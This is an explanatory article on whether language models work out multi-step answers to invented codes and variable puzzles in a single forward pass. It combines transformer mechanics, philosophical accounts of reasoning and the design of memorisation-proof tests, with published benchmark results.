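# Whether language models reason in a single pass when they apply invented codes and rules

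## How a language model answers without writing out steps

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes, for every entry in a fixed vocabulary, how likely that entry is to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A current model usually writes out its working before it answers a question that takes several steps. Sometimes it answers correctly without writing any working, and researchers want to know what happens inside the model when it does. Made-up codes and rules are a good way to find out, because no training text contains them.

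A small example:

> zib = 4; mup = zib + 3; dax = 2 × mup − 5; what is dax − zib?

Adding 3 to 4 makes mup 7. Doubling 7 and subtracting 5 makes dax 9, and 9 − 4 is 5. Each calculation needs the result of the one before it, so they must be done in order. Suppose a model replies only "5". The numbers 7 and 9 appear in neither the question nor the reply, so if the model used them, it computed them internally. Otherwise, it reached 5 another way. It could have copied the 5 at the end of the definition of dax, which would produce the same reply as a correct calculation.

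Researchers use puzzles very close to this one. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) sets ab to 51, defines da as 2ab − 21 and asks for the value of an expression containing da. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) uses programs without arithmetic, with lines such as k = 2, j = k and w = j, and asks for the value of w. Tracing a variable back to its number can take as many as four assignments, with irrelevant lines in between.

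### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. An invented name like "zib" may well be split into two tokens, but treating it as one makes no difference here. The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how these lists go through a stack of layers, each of which changes them a little, and how a last step turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each list has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. GPT-3, an older model from OpenAI, has 96 layers.

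A hidden state is the list of numbers that the model holds at one token position after one layer. The hidden states form a grid with a column for every token and a row for every layer. One forward pass fills the grid from the bottom row to the top and produces the next token.

This design is the transformer, which goes back to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between columns. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each column by itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write both parts as additions. Leaving out some rescaling, if h stands for the hidden states that enter a layer, the layer computes

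h′ = h + Attn(h)

and then passes on

h′ + MLP(h′).

At the word "mup" in the definition of dax, a layer's many attention heads work in parallel, and each computes a "query" from the hidden state there. Each head also computes a "key" and a "value" from the hidden state at every position it can access. Queries, keys and values are all lists of numbers. The head multiplies the query with each key to score how well they match, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, mixes the values in those proportions and adds the mixture (after one more multiplication) to the hidden state. If nearly all the weight falls on the place where the prompt defines mup, the head copies the model's information about mup from there to the current position. The MLP can then use that information, for instance by turning a 4 and a "plus 3" into a 7. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu,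 Morris and Levine, 2024) describes a layer in the same way, as a read followed by a computation.

A layer adds to a hidden state and leaves the old contents in place, so once a value such as the 7 is there, higher layers can keep using it unless, as Elhage and colleagues point out, some layer actively deletes it. Wu, Geiger and Millière compare the hidden states to the addressable memory of an ordinary computer, with attention fetching the stored values.

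### Where the 7 could be

A language model calculates at every token of the prompt, not just at the question mark. Each token goes through every layer, so the first semicolon gets as much processing as the question mark.

A column cannot draw on anything to its right. In *Attention Is All You Need*, the part of the transformer that generates text sets the score for every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero, and today's language models follow the same rule. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) proves that, as a result, if two texts begin with the same n tokens, the hidden states at those n positions are identical in every layer. The columns above "mup = zib + 3;" are therefore the same whether the question that follows is about dax − zib, mup × 100 or something unrelated, so no work done there can depend on the question.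 The model could still work out mup there, because everything it needs has already appeared in the text.

The hidden state at the word "mup" cannot contain the 7, because "zib + 3" comes later. The 7 can first appear in the hidden state at the "3", although the definition might still continue with "× 2". The semicolon is the first place where the definition is certainly complete.

Suppose a 7 has formed above that semicolon by layer 20 (the layer numbers are only for illustration). From layer 21 upwards, attention at any later position can fetch it. Attention at the semicolon after the definition of dax does this, and a 9 has formed there by layer 40. At layer 41 or above, attention at the last position of the prompt, where the model must produce the answer, fetches the 9 and the 4, and "5" gets the highest score after the last layer. At each stage the information moves up, and usually to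 the right, but never down. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) argues that information can therefore travel at most as many steps in one pass as there are layers, so a long enough chain will not fit.

The whole calculation could also happen in the last column. Attention there could fetch the raw 4, 3, 2 and 5, and successively higher layers could compute the 7, the 9 and the final 5. This saves no layers, because the three calculations still have to happen in order. But the last column comes after the question, so a model that works this way can skip variables irrelevant to the question. A model could also mix approaches, working out mup in an earlier column and dax in the last. All of these produce the same "5", so nobody can tell from the reply which one the model used.

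One reason to doubt the early version is that models learn by predicting the next token. After "mup = zib + 3;" the next token is "dax", and knowing that mup equals 7 doesn't help predict it, so it is unclear why training would produce a model that computes the value there.

Wu, Morris and Levine offer two explanations for early work of this kind. One is "pre-caching", where the model computes something useless at the current position because later positions will need it. The other is "breadcrumbs", where the features that best predict the next token also happen to help later, so the model does no extra work for later positions. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) traces the early work to the training signal, the corrections to the weights that follow from the model's prediction errors. Some of that signal comes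 from the very next token. Some comes from errors further on and travels back through attention, which corresponds to pre-caching. For example, a bad guess at the value of dax − zib can adjust the weights that should have produced a 7 several tokens earlier. The rest comes from circuit sharing. A model uses the same weights at every position, so if it learns to add because its training text is full of lines like "4 + 3 = 7", the same routine may also run at a semicolon, before the sum is needed.

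A model could therefore form an early 7 even if it has only been trained to predict the next token. Researchers have to measure whether a particular model does.

### What changes when the model writes

Now let the model write "mup is 7, dax is 9, so the answer is 5". Each of these tokens comes out of its own forward pass. After each pass the software adds the new token to the end of the text and runs the model again. (It stores what it needs from the old columns, which cannot change, and computes only the new one.)

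Once the "7" is on the page, it gets an embedding and enters at the bottom of the grid like any other token. Every layer can now use it, whereas the unwritten 7 that formed at layer 20 was unavailable to layers 1 to 20 at every other position. The calculation of dax and the final subtraction can therefore each start from the first layer, with the full stack ahead. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes written steps as a form of working memory and notes that they are the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones. In the terms He and colleagues use, a model that writes T tokens puts the information through T passes in sequence. A written token carries much less information than a hidden state, however, because it is a single entry from the vocabulary and a hidden state has thousands of numbers.

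Written steps are usually called chain of thought (CoT). *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) defines this as generating intermediate tokens, and conditioning on them, before answering. Developers now train "reasoning models" to do this at length, often in text that the user never sees. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, call written steps "explicit reasoning" and steps that stay in the hidden states "implicit reasoning". Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, associate implicit reasoning with a single forward pass. "Latent" and "no-CoT" reasoning mean much the same as implicit reasoning.

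A reply that shows no working can still take several passes. It is strictly single-pass only if its first token is the answer. In "The answer is 5", the model produces three words before the digit, and each adds a column to the grid. None of those words mentions 7 or 9, but the model may be able to use the extra columns for calculation, as it may with a row of meaningless dots (filler tokens).

A long answer can also serve as written steps, and this happens very often with codes. Suppose the task is to decode a ten-word message. The model produces the first token in a single pass, but by the tenth word it has had at least nine more passes and can read the nine words it has already written. If decoding one word depends on the word before, the earlier words serve as intermediate steps, even though the output appears to contain only the answer. Asking for a single digit avoids this.

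In an ordinary transformer, a hidden state goes through each layer once per pass. Some recent models are looped transformers, which send it through the same block of layers again before producing a token. Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs one stack of 22 layers twice, for a depth of 44 layers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses the technique too, though according to Fortune (2026) the company's researchers said they had limited its extent. A looped model still produces each token in one pass, but that pass goes through more layers than the model has separately.

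### Rules in the prompt and facts in the weights

A model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same while it answers. They contain nothing about zib, so anything the model uses about zib must come from the prompt, through attention. Picking up a task from the prompt is called in-context learning, an ability that *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) traces to work by Brown and others in 2020. "Learning" is a slightly odd word for it, since no weight changes and the effect ends when the text is gone. The term most often refers to prompts with worked examples. In one prompt from the paper, the sentence "the program was translated by a compiler" comes with the answer "translated (a compiler, the program)". The prompt then gives a new sentence about a small black cat chasing a big dog, and the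 model has to answer in the same format, with "chased (a small black cat, my big dog)". The example sits in its own columns of the grid, and later columns read from it, just as they might read the value of mup. It was unclear how trained models manage this, so Smolensky and colleagues designed a slightly modified transformer by hand to show at least one way it could work.

The zib problem is easier in one respect than a problem that gives only examples, because its prompt states the rules. With examples, the model has to find the rule as well as apply it. Subramani included a cipher of this sort in a set of questions written to try on GPT-6 Astra. The model sees "oyfjdnisdr rtqwainr acxz mynzbhhx" next to its meaning, "Think step by step", and has to decode another line. Each pair of letters stands for the letter midway between them in the alphabet. For example, o is 15 and y is 25, so their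 average is 20, and the twentieth letter is t. A wrong answer is hard to interpret, because the model may have missed the rule or may have found it and made a mistake applying it. Examples can also fit more than one rule. If the prompt shows only that 4 becomes 11, the rule could be "add 7" or "double it and add 3".

Much of the research on unwritten reasoning uses no invented codes or rules and asks models to combine facts from training. For example, a question in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) asks for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". The performer is John Lennon and his spouse is Yoko Ono, so the second lookup depends on the result of the first, much as dax depends on mup. But the model may also have learned a direct link from the song to Yoko Ono, since plenty of text mentions them together. With that link, it can answer correctly without identifying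 Lennon. It can't have learned such a link between dax and 5, because the code is invented.

Invented rules do not entirely remove the influence of training. Smolensky and colleagues are wary of a prompt that shows "twice x" becoming "x x", because a model might continue it correctly just from knowing English. They would want the same continuation if the prompt used "thrice" or the nonsense string "GBq3" in place of "twice". Names like zib and mup avoid this problem, but the arithmetic around them is not invented. The prompt doesn't include the fact that 4 plus 3 is 7, so the model must have learned it in training.

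## What would count as reasoning

When a model answers "5" to the zib puzzle in a single pass, two people can agree on everything the model did and still disagree about whether it reasoned. They are usually applying different standards, of which three are common.

Under a behavioural standard, a model reasons if it correctly applies rules it has not seen before, however the tester varies them. If the tester changes zib from 4 to 9, the answer becomes 10, so a model that copied the 5 from the definition of dax fails. The tester can also rename the variables, shuffle the lines or ask about mup. None of these tests requires looking inside the model.

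Under a mechanistic standard, a model that answers correctly counts as reasoning only if the intermediate values, 7 and 9, form in its hidden states and the answer depends on them.

Many philosophers who write about human inference set a different requirement, that the thinker draw the conclusion because she takes the premises to support it. A model would meet this requirement only if it settled on 5 because it took the three definitions to support 5.

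### The lookup table

The best-known argument against a purely behavioural standard comes from *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981). Block was writing about intelligence, by which he meant something like the possession of thought or reason. The view he argued against grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Because judges can be gullible, Block first revised the test so that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". This standard is very close to requiring right answers across all variations.

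Block then described a machine that would pass the test. Two people typing for an hour can produce only a finite number of conversations, and a huge team of programmers would list every one in which at least one side talks sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine would never say anything silly, but Block concluded that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever reply in advance. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other.

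A table like this for the zib puzzle would be tiny. If each of the puzzle's four numbers is a digit from 1 to 9, there are 9⁴ = 6,561 versions, and a system that stored the answer to each could get them all right without doing any addition.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows that it lacks intelligence, and that its inner processes are irrelevant. On this view, a good enough test would expose the table. A tester could certainly expose the list of 6,561 answers by adding a fourth definition. It is harder to see what would expose Block's full machine, since its programmers have covered every possible hour of conversation.

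The other objection is the table's size. Block roughly estimates that an hour's conversation would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That is fair, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to explain an actual model's answers by a table. A puzzle with ten definitions in a row, each using one of three operations and one of nine digits, has 27¹⁰ versions, about 200 trillion, before anyone varies the names. If a model got a random sample of these right, it could not be because it had stored them all.

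Anyone who argues this way concedes something to Block, though. He considers amending the definition so that sensible replies count only if the machine avoids an explosion of search, and he points out that this is already a condition on what happens inside the machine. Likewise, a tester who says that the table wouldn't fit is using behaviour as evidence about the mechanism, which seems reasonable.

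A hybrid that Block also mentions is a more realistic worry than a complete table. It combines a fairly small store of conversations with a "bag of tricks" like the one in Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist in two hundred lines of code by picking out key words such as "father". A language model could well handle invented rules in a similar way, using some memorised sums, a tendency to copy nearby digits and good estimates of which answers are common.

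### Plus or quus

Saul Kripke raised a different problem in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Sider, in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, gives the function at the centre of it, "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise 5.

Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, imagines that she has only ever added numbers below 57 and now has to compute 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic asks what makes her so sure that she used "+" in the past to mean plus and not quus, which would make the answer 5. All her earlier sums fit both functions. She also can't say that she once gave herself the rule, because, as Kripke writes, "I gave myself only a finite number of examples instantiating this function." His sceptic concludes that no fact about a speaker settles which rule she meant.

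Part of this problem is a common one that testers can address by trying more cases. A model that gets every sum below 100 right may get larger sums wrong, so a tester should include some of those. When a prompt gives only examples, more than one rule can fit them, and a tester may mark a model wrong for following a valid rule that the tester didn't have in mind.

It is harder to say whether a model that goes wrong above 100 is adding badly or following a different rule perfectly. The answers it is disposed to give don't easily settle this, because they include its mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists systematic errors among the standard difficulties for dispositional accounts of rule-following, along with the fact that dispositions are finite while a rule like addition covers infinitely many cases.

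Looking inside the model helps somewhat. If the same machinery handles 4 + 3 and 68 + 57 and only gets less precise as the numbers grow, it is reasonable to call the failures errors in addition. That description doesn't fit if a separate part of the network outputs 5 whenever a number is large. Kripke's sceptic could ask his question again about the machinery, which is as finite as a list of answers. Experimenters don't need to answer him, because they only want to know which of a few specific procedures the model ran on the puzzles it was given.

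### Gaps in ability

An accuracy score treats all errors alike, but Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, were more interested in which errors go together. Nobody who speaks English can say "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book might well have such gaps, because they could learn any part of the book without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn call the absence of such gaps systematicity. They find it in inference too, where no mind infers P from "P and Q and R" and from "P and S" but not from "P and Q".

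They used this as an argument against neural networks as a theory of the mind. In the networks they had in mind, a representation has no internal parts, so nothing connects the ability to make one inference with the ability to make another like it. If minds were such networks, they wrote, there could be minds that simplify only premises acquired on Tuesdays. Since there are no such minds, they concluded that thoughts must have reusable parts and that mental processes must respond to how the parts fit together. A part must also mean the same thing wherever it occurs. Turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference works only if "slower than" means the same thing both times. In the zib puzzle, "mup" must likewise mean the same thing in the line that defines it and in the next line, which uses it.

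A model that can handle "mup = zib + 3" should also handle "zib = mup + 3", so testers can learn more from which puzzles a model fails than from its overall score. If it gets 90% right, the other 10% may be scattered, or they may all be puzzles in which the names come in reverse alphabetical order. The second pattern would suggest that the model has memorized particular forms, like entries in a phrase book, instead of learning a general rule. A model that copes with three definitions but not thirty has no such gap in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, because they allow in a footnote for a mind that manages a short inference but fails on a longer one of the same logical type.

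Smolensky and colleagues designed their transformer with a forty-year-old debate in mind, about whether neural networks can process symbols systematically. They wrote symbolic programs from rules of the form "if the workspace meets this condition, take this action" and compiled them into a network's weights, so they know what every connection contributes. A transformer of roughly the usual kind can therefore process symbols systematically. They leave open whether training produces anything similar, and they say that when current networks fail to recombine familiar parts, the failures are often dramatic.

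Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, is more optimistic about trained models. She argues that they can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990, although Davies denied that neural networks could. Roughly, his definition requires one inner state to be the common cause of a family of related responses. In the zib puzzle, that state would be a single adding mechanism that produces all the sums, rather than a separate stored answer for each.

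### Steps that never happen in order

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, look for such mechanisms directly. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) bring together recent findings that, they argue, challenge the view that models rely solely on superficial statistics. In their view, models develop internal structures that function like the kind of understanding that consists in seeing connections.

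For the zib puzzle, the mechanistic standard requires finding a 7 in a hidden state and showing that changing it changes the answer. The second test is needed because the later layers might not use the 7. If an experimenter replaces the 7 with a 10, dax should become 15 and the reply should become 11.

A model that passes this check seems to do enough to count as reasoning, even if it only looks up each step in its weights, retrieving 4 + 3 = 7 and then 2 × 7 = 14. A person who knows her times tables does the same. Block's machine stores whole conversations, whereas this model stores small facts and uses the result of each lookup to choose the next, so it can solve puzzles whose answers nobody stored.

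A harder case is a model that gets the right answer without computing the intermediate values 7 and 9. It could combine the definitions before putting in the value of zib. If z stands for zib, then mup is z + 3, and dax is 2(z + 3) − 5, or 2z + 1. So dax − zib is z + 1, which is 5 when z = 4. An experimenter who searches this model's hidden states for 7 and 9 will find neither, and may report that the model used a shortcut.

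The same trick lets a model do much of the work in parallel. Each definition turns a number x into ax + b, and applying two in a row is equivalent to applying a single definition of the same form. Given a chain of eight, a model could merge neighbouring pairs simultaneously, then merge the four results into two and the two into one. That takes three rounds and a final substitution, whereas applying the definitions one at a time takes eight steps.

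On a literal reading of the mechanistic standard, this isn't reasoning, because the steps the tester had in mind never took place. Yet a student who simplified the algebra first would get full marks. Block has a good reply to this kind of strictness. He imagines Martians who behave just like us but whose minds work differently, as if their designers had made other engineering choices. Denying that they are intelligent for that reason, he says, would be "crude human chauvinism". His own view rules out some inner processes but doesn't require any particular one.

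The parallel method should count as reasoning because its answer depends on intermediate values of its own, such as 2z + 1, and its later merges need the results of earlier ones. But a tester can't conclude from eight solved definitions that the model took eight dependent steps. The experiment also becomes harder, because someone has to think of the method before looking for its traces.

### Drawing a conclusion

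Some philosophers would say that none of this amounts to inference. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, starts with someone who wakes up and recalls that it rained last night. She knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, and she concludes that they are. It can't be enough for inference that the first two beliefs cause the third. Boghossian imagines a depressive who, whenever he thinks "I am having so much fun", goes on to think about how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought causes the second, but he doesn't infer the second from the first. He lacks what Boghossian calls taking. To infer, a thinker must take his premises to support his conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that.

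If this is right, the mechanistic standard leaves something out, because it requires only that the 7 help cause the 9 and that the 9 help cause the 5. The taking condition also explains a puzzling case. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the Peano axioms of arithmetic. Yet according to Boghossian, someone who jumped straight from the axioms to the theorem, with no knowledge of the proof, wouldn't be making an inference at all, not even a rash one, because no ordinary person can take the axioms to support the theorem without the steps between. A person who glanced at the zib puzzle and simply found "5" in his head would be in a similar position, even though he would have skipped far fewer steps.

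It is hard to say what taking is. If it is a further belief that the premises support the conclusion, the thinker seems to need another inference to get from that belief to the conclusion, and this inference needs its own taking, and so on without end. Boghossian tries instead to treat inference as following a rule, and runs into the same difficulty. To follow the rule "answer any email immediately", you have to recognise that an email has arrived and conclude that the rule requires you to answer it, which is itself an inference. He ends up inclined to accept rule-following as something that nobody can analyse further.

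Wright (2012), in his comments on Boghossian's paper, proposed dropping the taking condition. Boghossian kept it, and in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018) he tried to stop the regress by suggesting that a thinker gets into the taking state through an intuition, which needs no inference behind it. The state then guides her without further deduction, much as a tennis player's intention to hit a backhand if the ball comes to her left guides her stroke.

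If a standing state can guide a thinker without any inference, why couldn't a state in a neural network do the same? Boghossian's answer is that inference involves responsibility. In his sense of inference, the premises become the thinker's reason for the conclusion, and she is answerable for having reasoned well or badly. He writes that nobody holds a machine responsible for its reasoning, and that at most we might blame its designers, builders or users. His account therefore excludes machines, along with the unconscious processes of the human visual system, and no measurement of hidden states could change that. He does allow that transitions between representations, driven by their content, may account for what people are tempted to call inference in machines. Interpretability researchers are looking for roughly this kind of transition, so Boghossian's disagreement with them would be mostly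 about whether to call it inference.

Asking the model how it got 5 doesn't help. Boghossian rejects the idea that your reasons are whatever you would cite if asked. What you would cite may be very good evidence of your reasons, but citing something can't make it your reason. With a language model even the evidence is doubtful, because the model produces its explanation in later passes, which may do the sum again.

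### "Genuine" reasoning and misleading words

Researchers who deny that language models reason often specify "genuine" reasoning. De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) write in *Semantic Deception* that earlier work suggests language models "do not genuinely engage in human-like reasoning" and rely on word probabilities and associations. To test this, they wrote addition problems in an invented code that used a word for each digit and sign. In one prompt, 34825 + 6071 became "what is the capital of France , answer in one word". The correct answer was 40896, or the same number in code.

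The test covered four models, all since overtaken by newer ones. GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3 always recognised that they had to add. The two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek r1, did worse, and o1 sometimes answered the question that the wording suggested. All four could write out steps, so the results aren't direct evidence about single-pass answers, but they raise the general question of whether a model that familiar words can mislead was reasoning at all.

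People also make mistakes on tasks they know how to do. Someone asked to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue will hesitate and sometimes say "red", but nobody concludes that she can't name colours. Similarly, hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", but Fodor and Pylyshyn blame limited memory and attention rather than ignorance of the grammar, since people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper.

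The experiment's details fit this reading better than they fit the conclusion that the models did not reason. When the code used meaningless letters or unrelated words, the models nearly always attempted the sum. In some of the confused replies, a model did the addition correctly and then gave a different answer, so the calculation took place but something else determined the final answer.

One can blame any failure on distraction, so it matters which wording causes the failure. A model that succeeds with neutral names but fails with misleading ones has a method that the names' other associations sometimes override. A model that succeeds with familiar wording but fails with invented words like "zib" and "mup" was probably relying on the familiar wording. Both models could have the same average accuracy.

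Calling reasoning "genuine" probably adds little here. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* (2025) calls the usual contrast between statistics and rule-following "way too generic" to explain how language models do mathematics. A network can learn a procedure for adding from the statistics of text. De Leeuw and colleagues ask whether models reason as humans do, while Beckmann and Queloz claim only a functional analogy, so both groups could be right.

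The mechanistic standard is the right one for judging whether a model worked out dax in a single pass, with behavioural tests as evidence. The philosophical standard mainly concerns whether there is a thinker answerable for the conclusion. The three standards give the following results for the zib puzzle.

| Standard | What would satisfy it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The model answers "10" when zib is 9, and stays right when the tester renames the variables, shuffles the lines or swaps the roles of zib and mup | The model still answers "5" when zib is 9, or its errors follow something irrelevant, such as the choice of names |
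| Mechanistic | A 7 and a 9 form in the hidden states, and the answer becomes 11 when an experimenter changes the 7 to a 10; for a model that merges definitions, the same kind of evidence about 2z + 1 | A 7 is present but changing it never affects the answer, or the answer turns out to depend on a copied digit |
| Philosophical (Boghossian's version) | A thinker takes the definitions to support 5, concludes 5 for that reason and is responsible for the inference; no reply or hidden state could establish this alone | The "5" comes from a process for which nobody holds the model itself responsible, which for Boghossian already excludes machines |

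## Designing a code or rule the model cannot have memorised

Right answers are good evidence of reasoning only if the model has not memorised them. Invented names like zib and mup help, but a new code can still have answers that are easy to guess. It can also be hard because of factors that have little to do with reasoning, such as how the software splits the code's words into tokens.

### Building the test

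Suppose a prompt lists ten nonsense words, each standing for a different digit, and asks for the last digit of vek + lom + tas. If vek is 3, lom is 9 and tas is 6, the sum is 18 and the answer is 8. The model has to look up three digits and add them.

A program should draw a fresh code for every prompt. There are about 3.6 million ways to pair ten words with ten digits, and the program can change the words as well. A fixed code stops being new once someone posts the prompts online and they end up in training data, so it is safer to publish the program than the prompts.

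The answers should be evenly spread, so the question asks only for the last digit. If the code is random, all ten answers are equally likely and a model that guesses scores 10%. Multiplication would make some answers more common than others. The product ends in 0 for 13 of the 45 possible pairs of different digits, so a model could score 29% by always replying "0".

Each step also needs its own test. "Which digit does lom stand for?" tests the lookup, and "What is the last digit of 3 + 9 + 6?" tests the addition. Suppose a model gets 80% of the lookups and 95% of the sums right. If its errors are independent, it should solve about 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 49%, of the full puzzles. A much lower score would mean the model has trouble combining the steps, while a much higher one would suggest it has another way to get the answer.

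The tester should then run every code word through the model's tokeniser, the software that cuts text into tokens. If it keeps "vek" whole but splits "tas" in two, the model has to put "tas" back together before it can look it up, which makes some code words unintentionally harder than others. Each developer has its own tokeniser, so a tester who compares models has to repeat the check for each one.

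Finally, the test needs comparison versions. One asks for 3 + 9 + 6 in ordinary digits, and the difference in scores shows how much the code lowers the model's accuracy. Another leaves out the list of meanings, which makes the puzzle unsolvable, so a model that still scores well above 10% is getting its answers from somewhere other than the code.

Tests of this general kind became popular in 2023 and 2024. Researchers gave models "counterfactual" versions of familiar tasks, such as adding in base 9, decoding messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and continuing letter patterns in a shuffled alphabet. Models usually did worse on these than on the familiar versions. They also decoded a shift of 13 places, which is common on the internet, better than rarer shifts that are no harder. None of the more recent tests below takes every precaution, and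 most let the models write out steps.

### New symbols for familiar problems

De Leeuw and colleagues coded ordinary additions by changing only the symbols. Read as ordinary text, a coded sum could be nonsense, a statement, a request or a question. This table gives the percentage of sums each model answered correctly in each version, out of 50 replies.

| What the coded sum looks like | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek v3 | DeepSeek r1 |
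|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless strings of letters | 94 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Unrelated words | 90 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| A statement | 82 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| A request for a longer text | 60 | 100 | 94 | 60 |
| A question with a one-word answer | 40 | 94 | 88 | 40 |

GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94% to 40% because it made more mistakes in decoding or in adding. It attempted the sum every time, so the drop did not come from naming capital cities instead. De Leeuw and colleagues did not test decoding separately, so we can't tell which step caused the drop.

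Another possible cause is the wording of some questions, which end with a phrase like "answer in one word". De Leeuw and colleagues accept that this could have affected the results. A model that took the phrase as an instruction may have written out less of its working.

The exact percentages deserve little weight because the 50 replies cover only five different sums, each repeated ten times. The figures for GPT-4o and DeepSeek r1 are also identical in four of the five rows, which may be a coincidence or a mistake in the published table. All four models date from 2024 and early 2025. De Leeuw and colleagues tried a few of the sentences on a newer model, o3, and printed one reply, which identified the sum but gave 9496 instead of 40896.

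Changing the symbols is easy when they are arbitrary, as digits are, but much harder when the rule depends on the symbols themselves. Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LINGOLY-TOO*, faced this problem with 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle gives some words or phrases in a language that the student probably doesn't know, with translations, and the student has to work out the grammar and translate more. A model may already know the language, as GPT-5 can translate Welsh, for instance, and then it doesn't need to work out the grammar.

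They therefore re-spelled the languages by swapping letters. A random swap could have ruined the puzzles. For example, one puzzle is about the Turkish ending that means "without", which is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. The vowels in each pair sound similar, and a swap that separated them would hide the pattern. So people with experience of these competitions wrote rules for each puzzle about which letters could be swapped. Two medallists from the international competition checked a sample of the re-spelled puzzles and found that the same steps still solved every one.

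The best models scored about 0.59 out of 1 on the original puzzles, but none scored above 0.48 on the re-spelled ones. GPT-5 was the strongest. Scores fell far more for some well-known languages, by 0.59 for the Japanese and Finnish puzzles and 0.57 for the Italian one, as one would expect if the models had been using what they had learned about those languages.

Khouja and colleagues also tested versions of the puzzles without the information needed to solve them. GPT-4o still got 8% on the original puzzles, and correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh, but it got only 2% on the re-spelled puzzles. The researchers could partly separate knowledge of a language from memory of a puzzle by using five puzzles that the competition had not yet published online. Re-spelling these lowered scores by a similar amount, so memorised answers can't fully explain the drop.

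Some of the drop may occur because strange spelling is hard to work with. Khouja and colleagues gave six of the easier puzzles to 172 people, who did 5.7% worse on the re-spelled versions. Reasoning models did 5.8% worse on the same puzzles, while the average across all models fell further, from 0.45 to 0.37. Reasoning models may lose about as much as people do on easy puzzles, so it would be wrong to attribute the full difference between 0.59 and 0.48 to lost knowledge.

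They also tested whether unusual spellings might cause trouble by splitting into unhelpful tokens. When they made one model, Aya-23-35B, take in every letter separately, its score on the re-spelled puzzles fell from 5.0% to 3.5%. This is some evidence that tokenisation was not the problem, though a model that scores so low to begin with is a poor choice for this test.

Writing out steps helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 0.44 on the re-spelled puzzles with its "thinking" mode on and 0.30 with it off. Even the 0.30 is not a single-pass score, because many of the answers are words or phrases that take several tokens.

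These scores are now old. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 earned a score equivalent to a gold medal on unseen problems from that year's International Linguistics Olympiad, marked by members of the official jury. Nobody had re-spelled the languages, so the result isn't directly comparable with 0.48, but it is evidence against the idea that current models are generally bad at finding rules in unfamiliar languages. It doesn't show what they can do without written steps.

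### A code that nobody could learn

An unsolvable version can also serve as the main comparison. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) replaced some of the tokens in ordinary texts with other tokens. In the reversible version, "school" might become "apple" wherever it occurs. In the irreversible version, each "school" becomes a different random token, so there is no code to learn. A model sees 20 correctly labelled texts, such as product reviews marked positive or negative, and then labels another. Both versions replace the same tokens, so if a model does better on the reversible one, the consistency of the code must have helped it.

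Models tend to do better with common tokens, so Fang and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into ten groups by frequency and swapped tokens only within a group. They also chose examples that contained the words replaced in the text to be labelled, because a model can't learn a code word that doesn't appear in the examples.

The differences were small. Across four models and four sets of texts, they ranged from 0.5 points in favour of the irreversible version to 9.5 points in favour of the reversible one. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, labelled 64.7% of Amazon reviews correctly in the irreversible version and 72.3% in the reversible one. With 50 examples, that difference grew to 10.1 points. A Llama model nearly nine times larger got more answers right overall, but the difference between the two versions stayed about the same.

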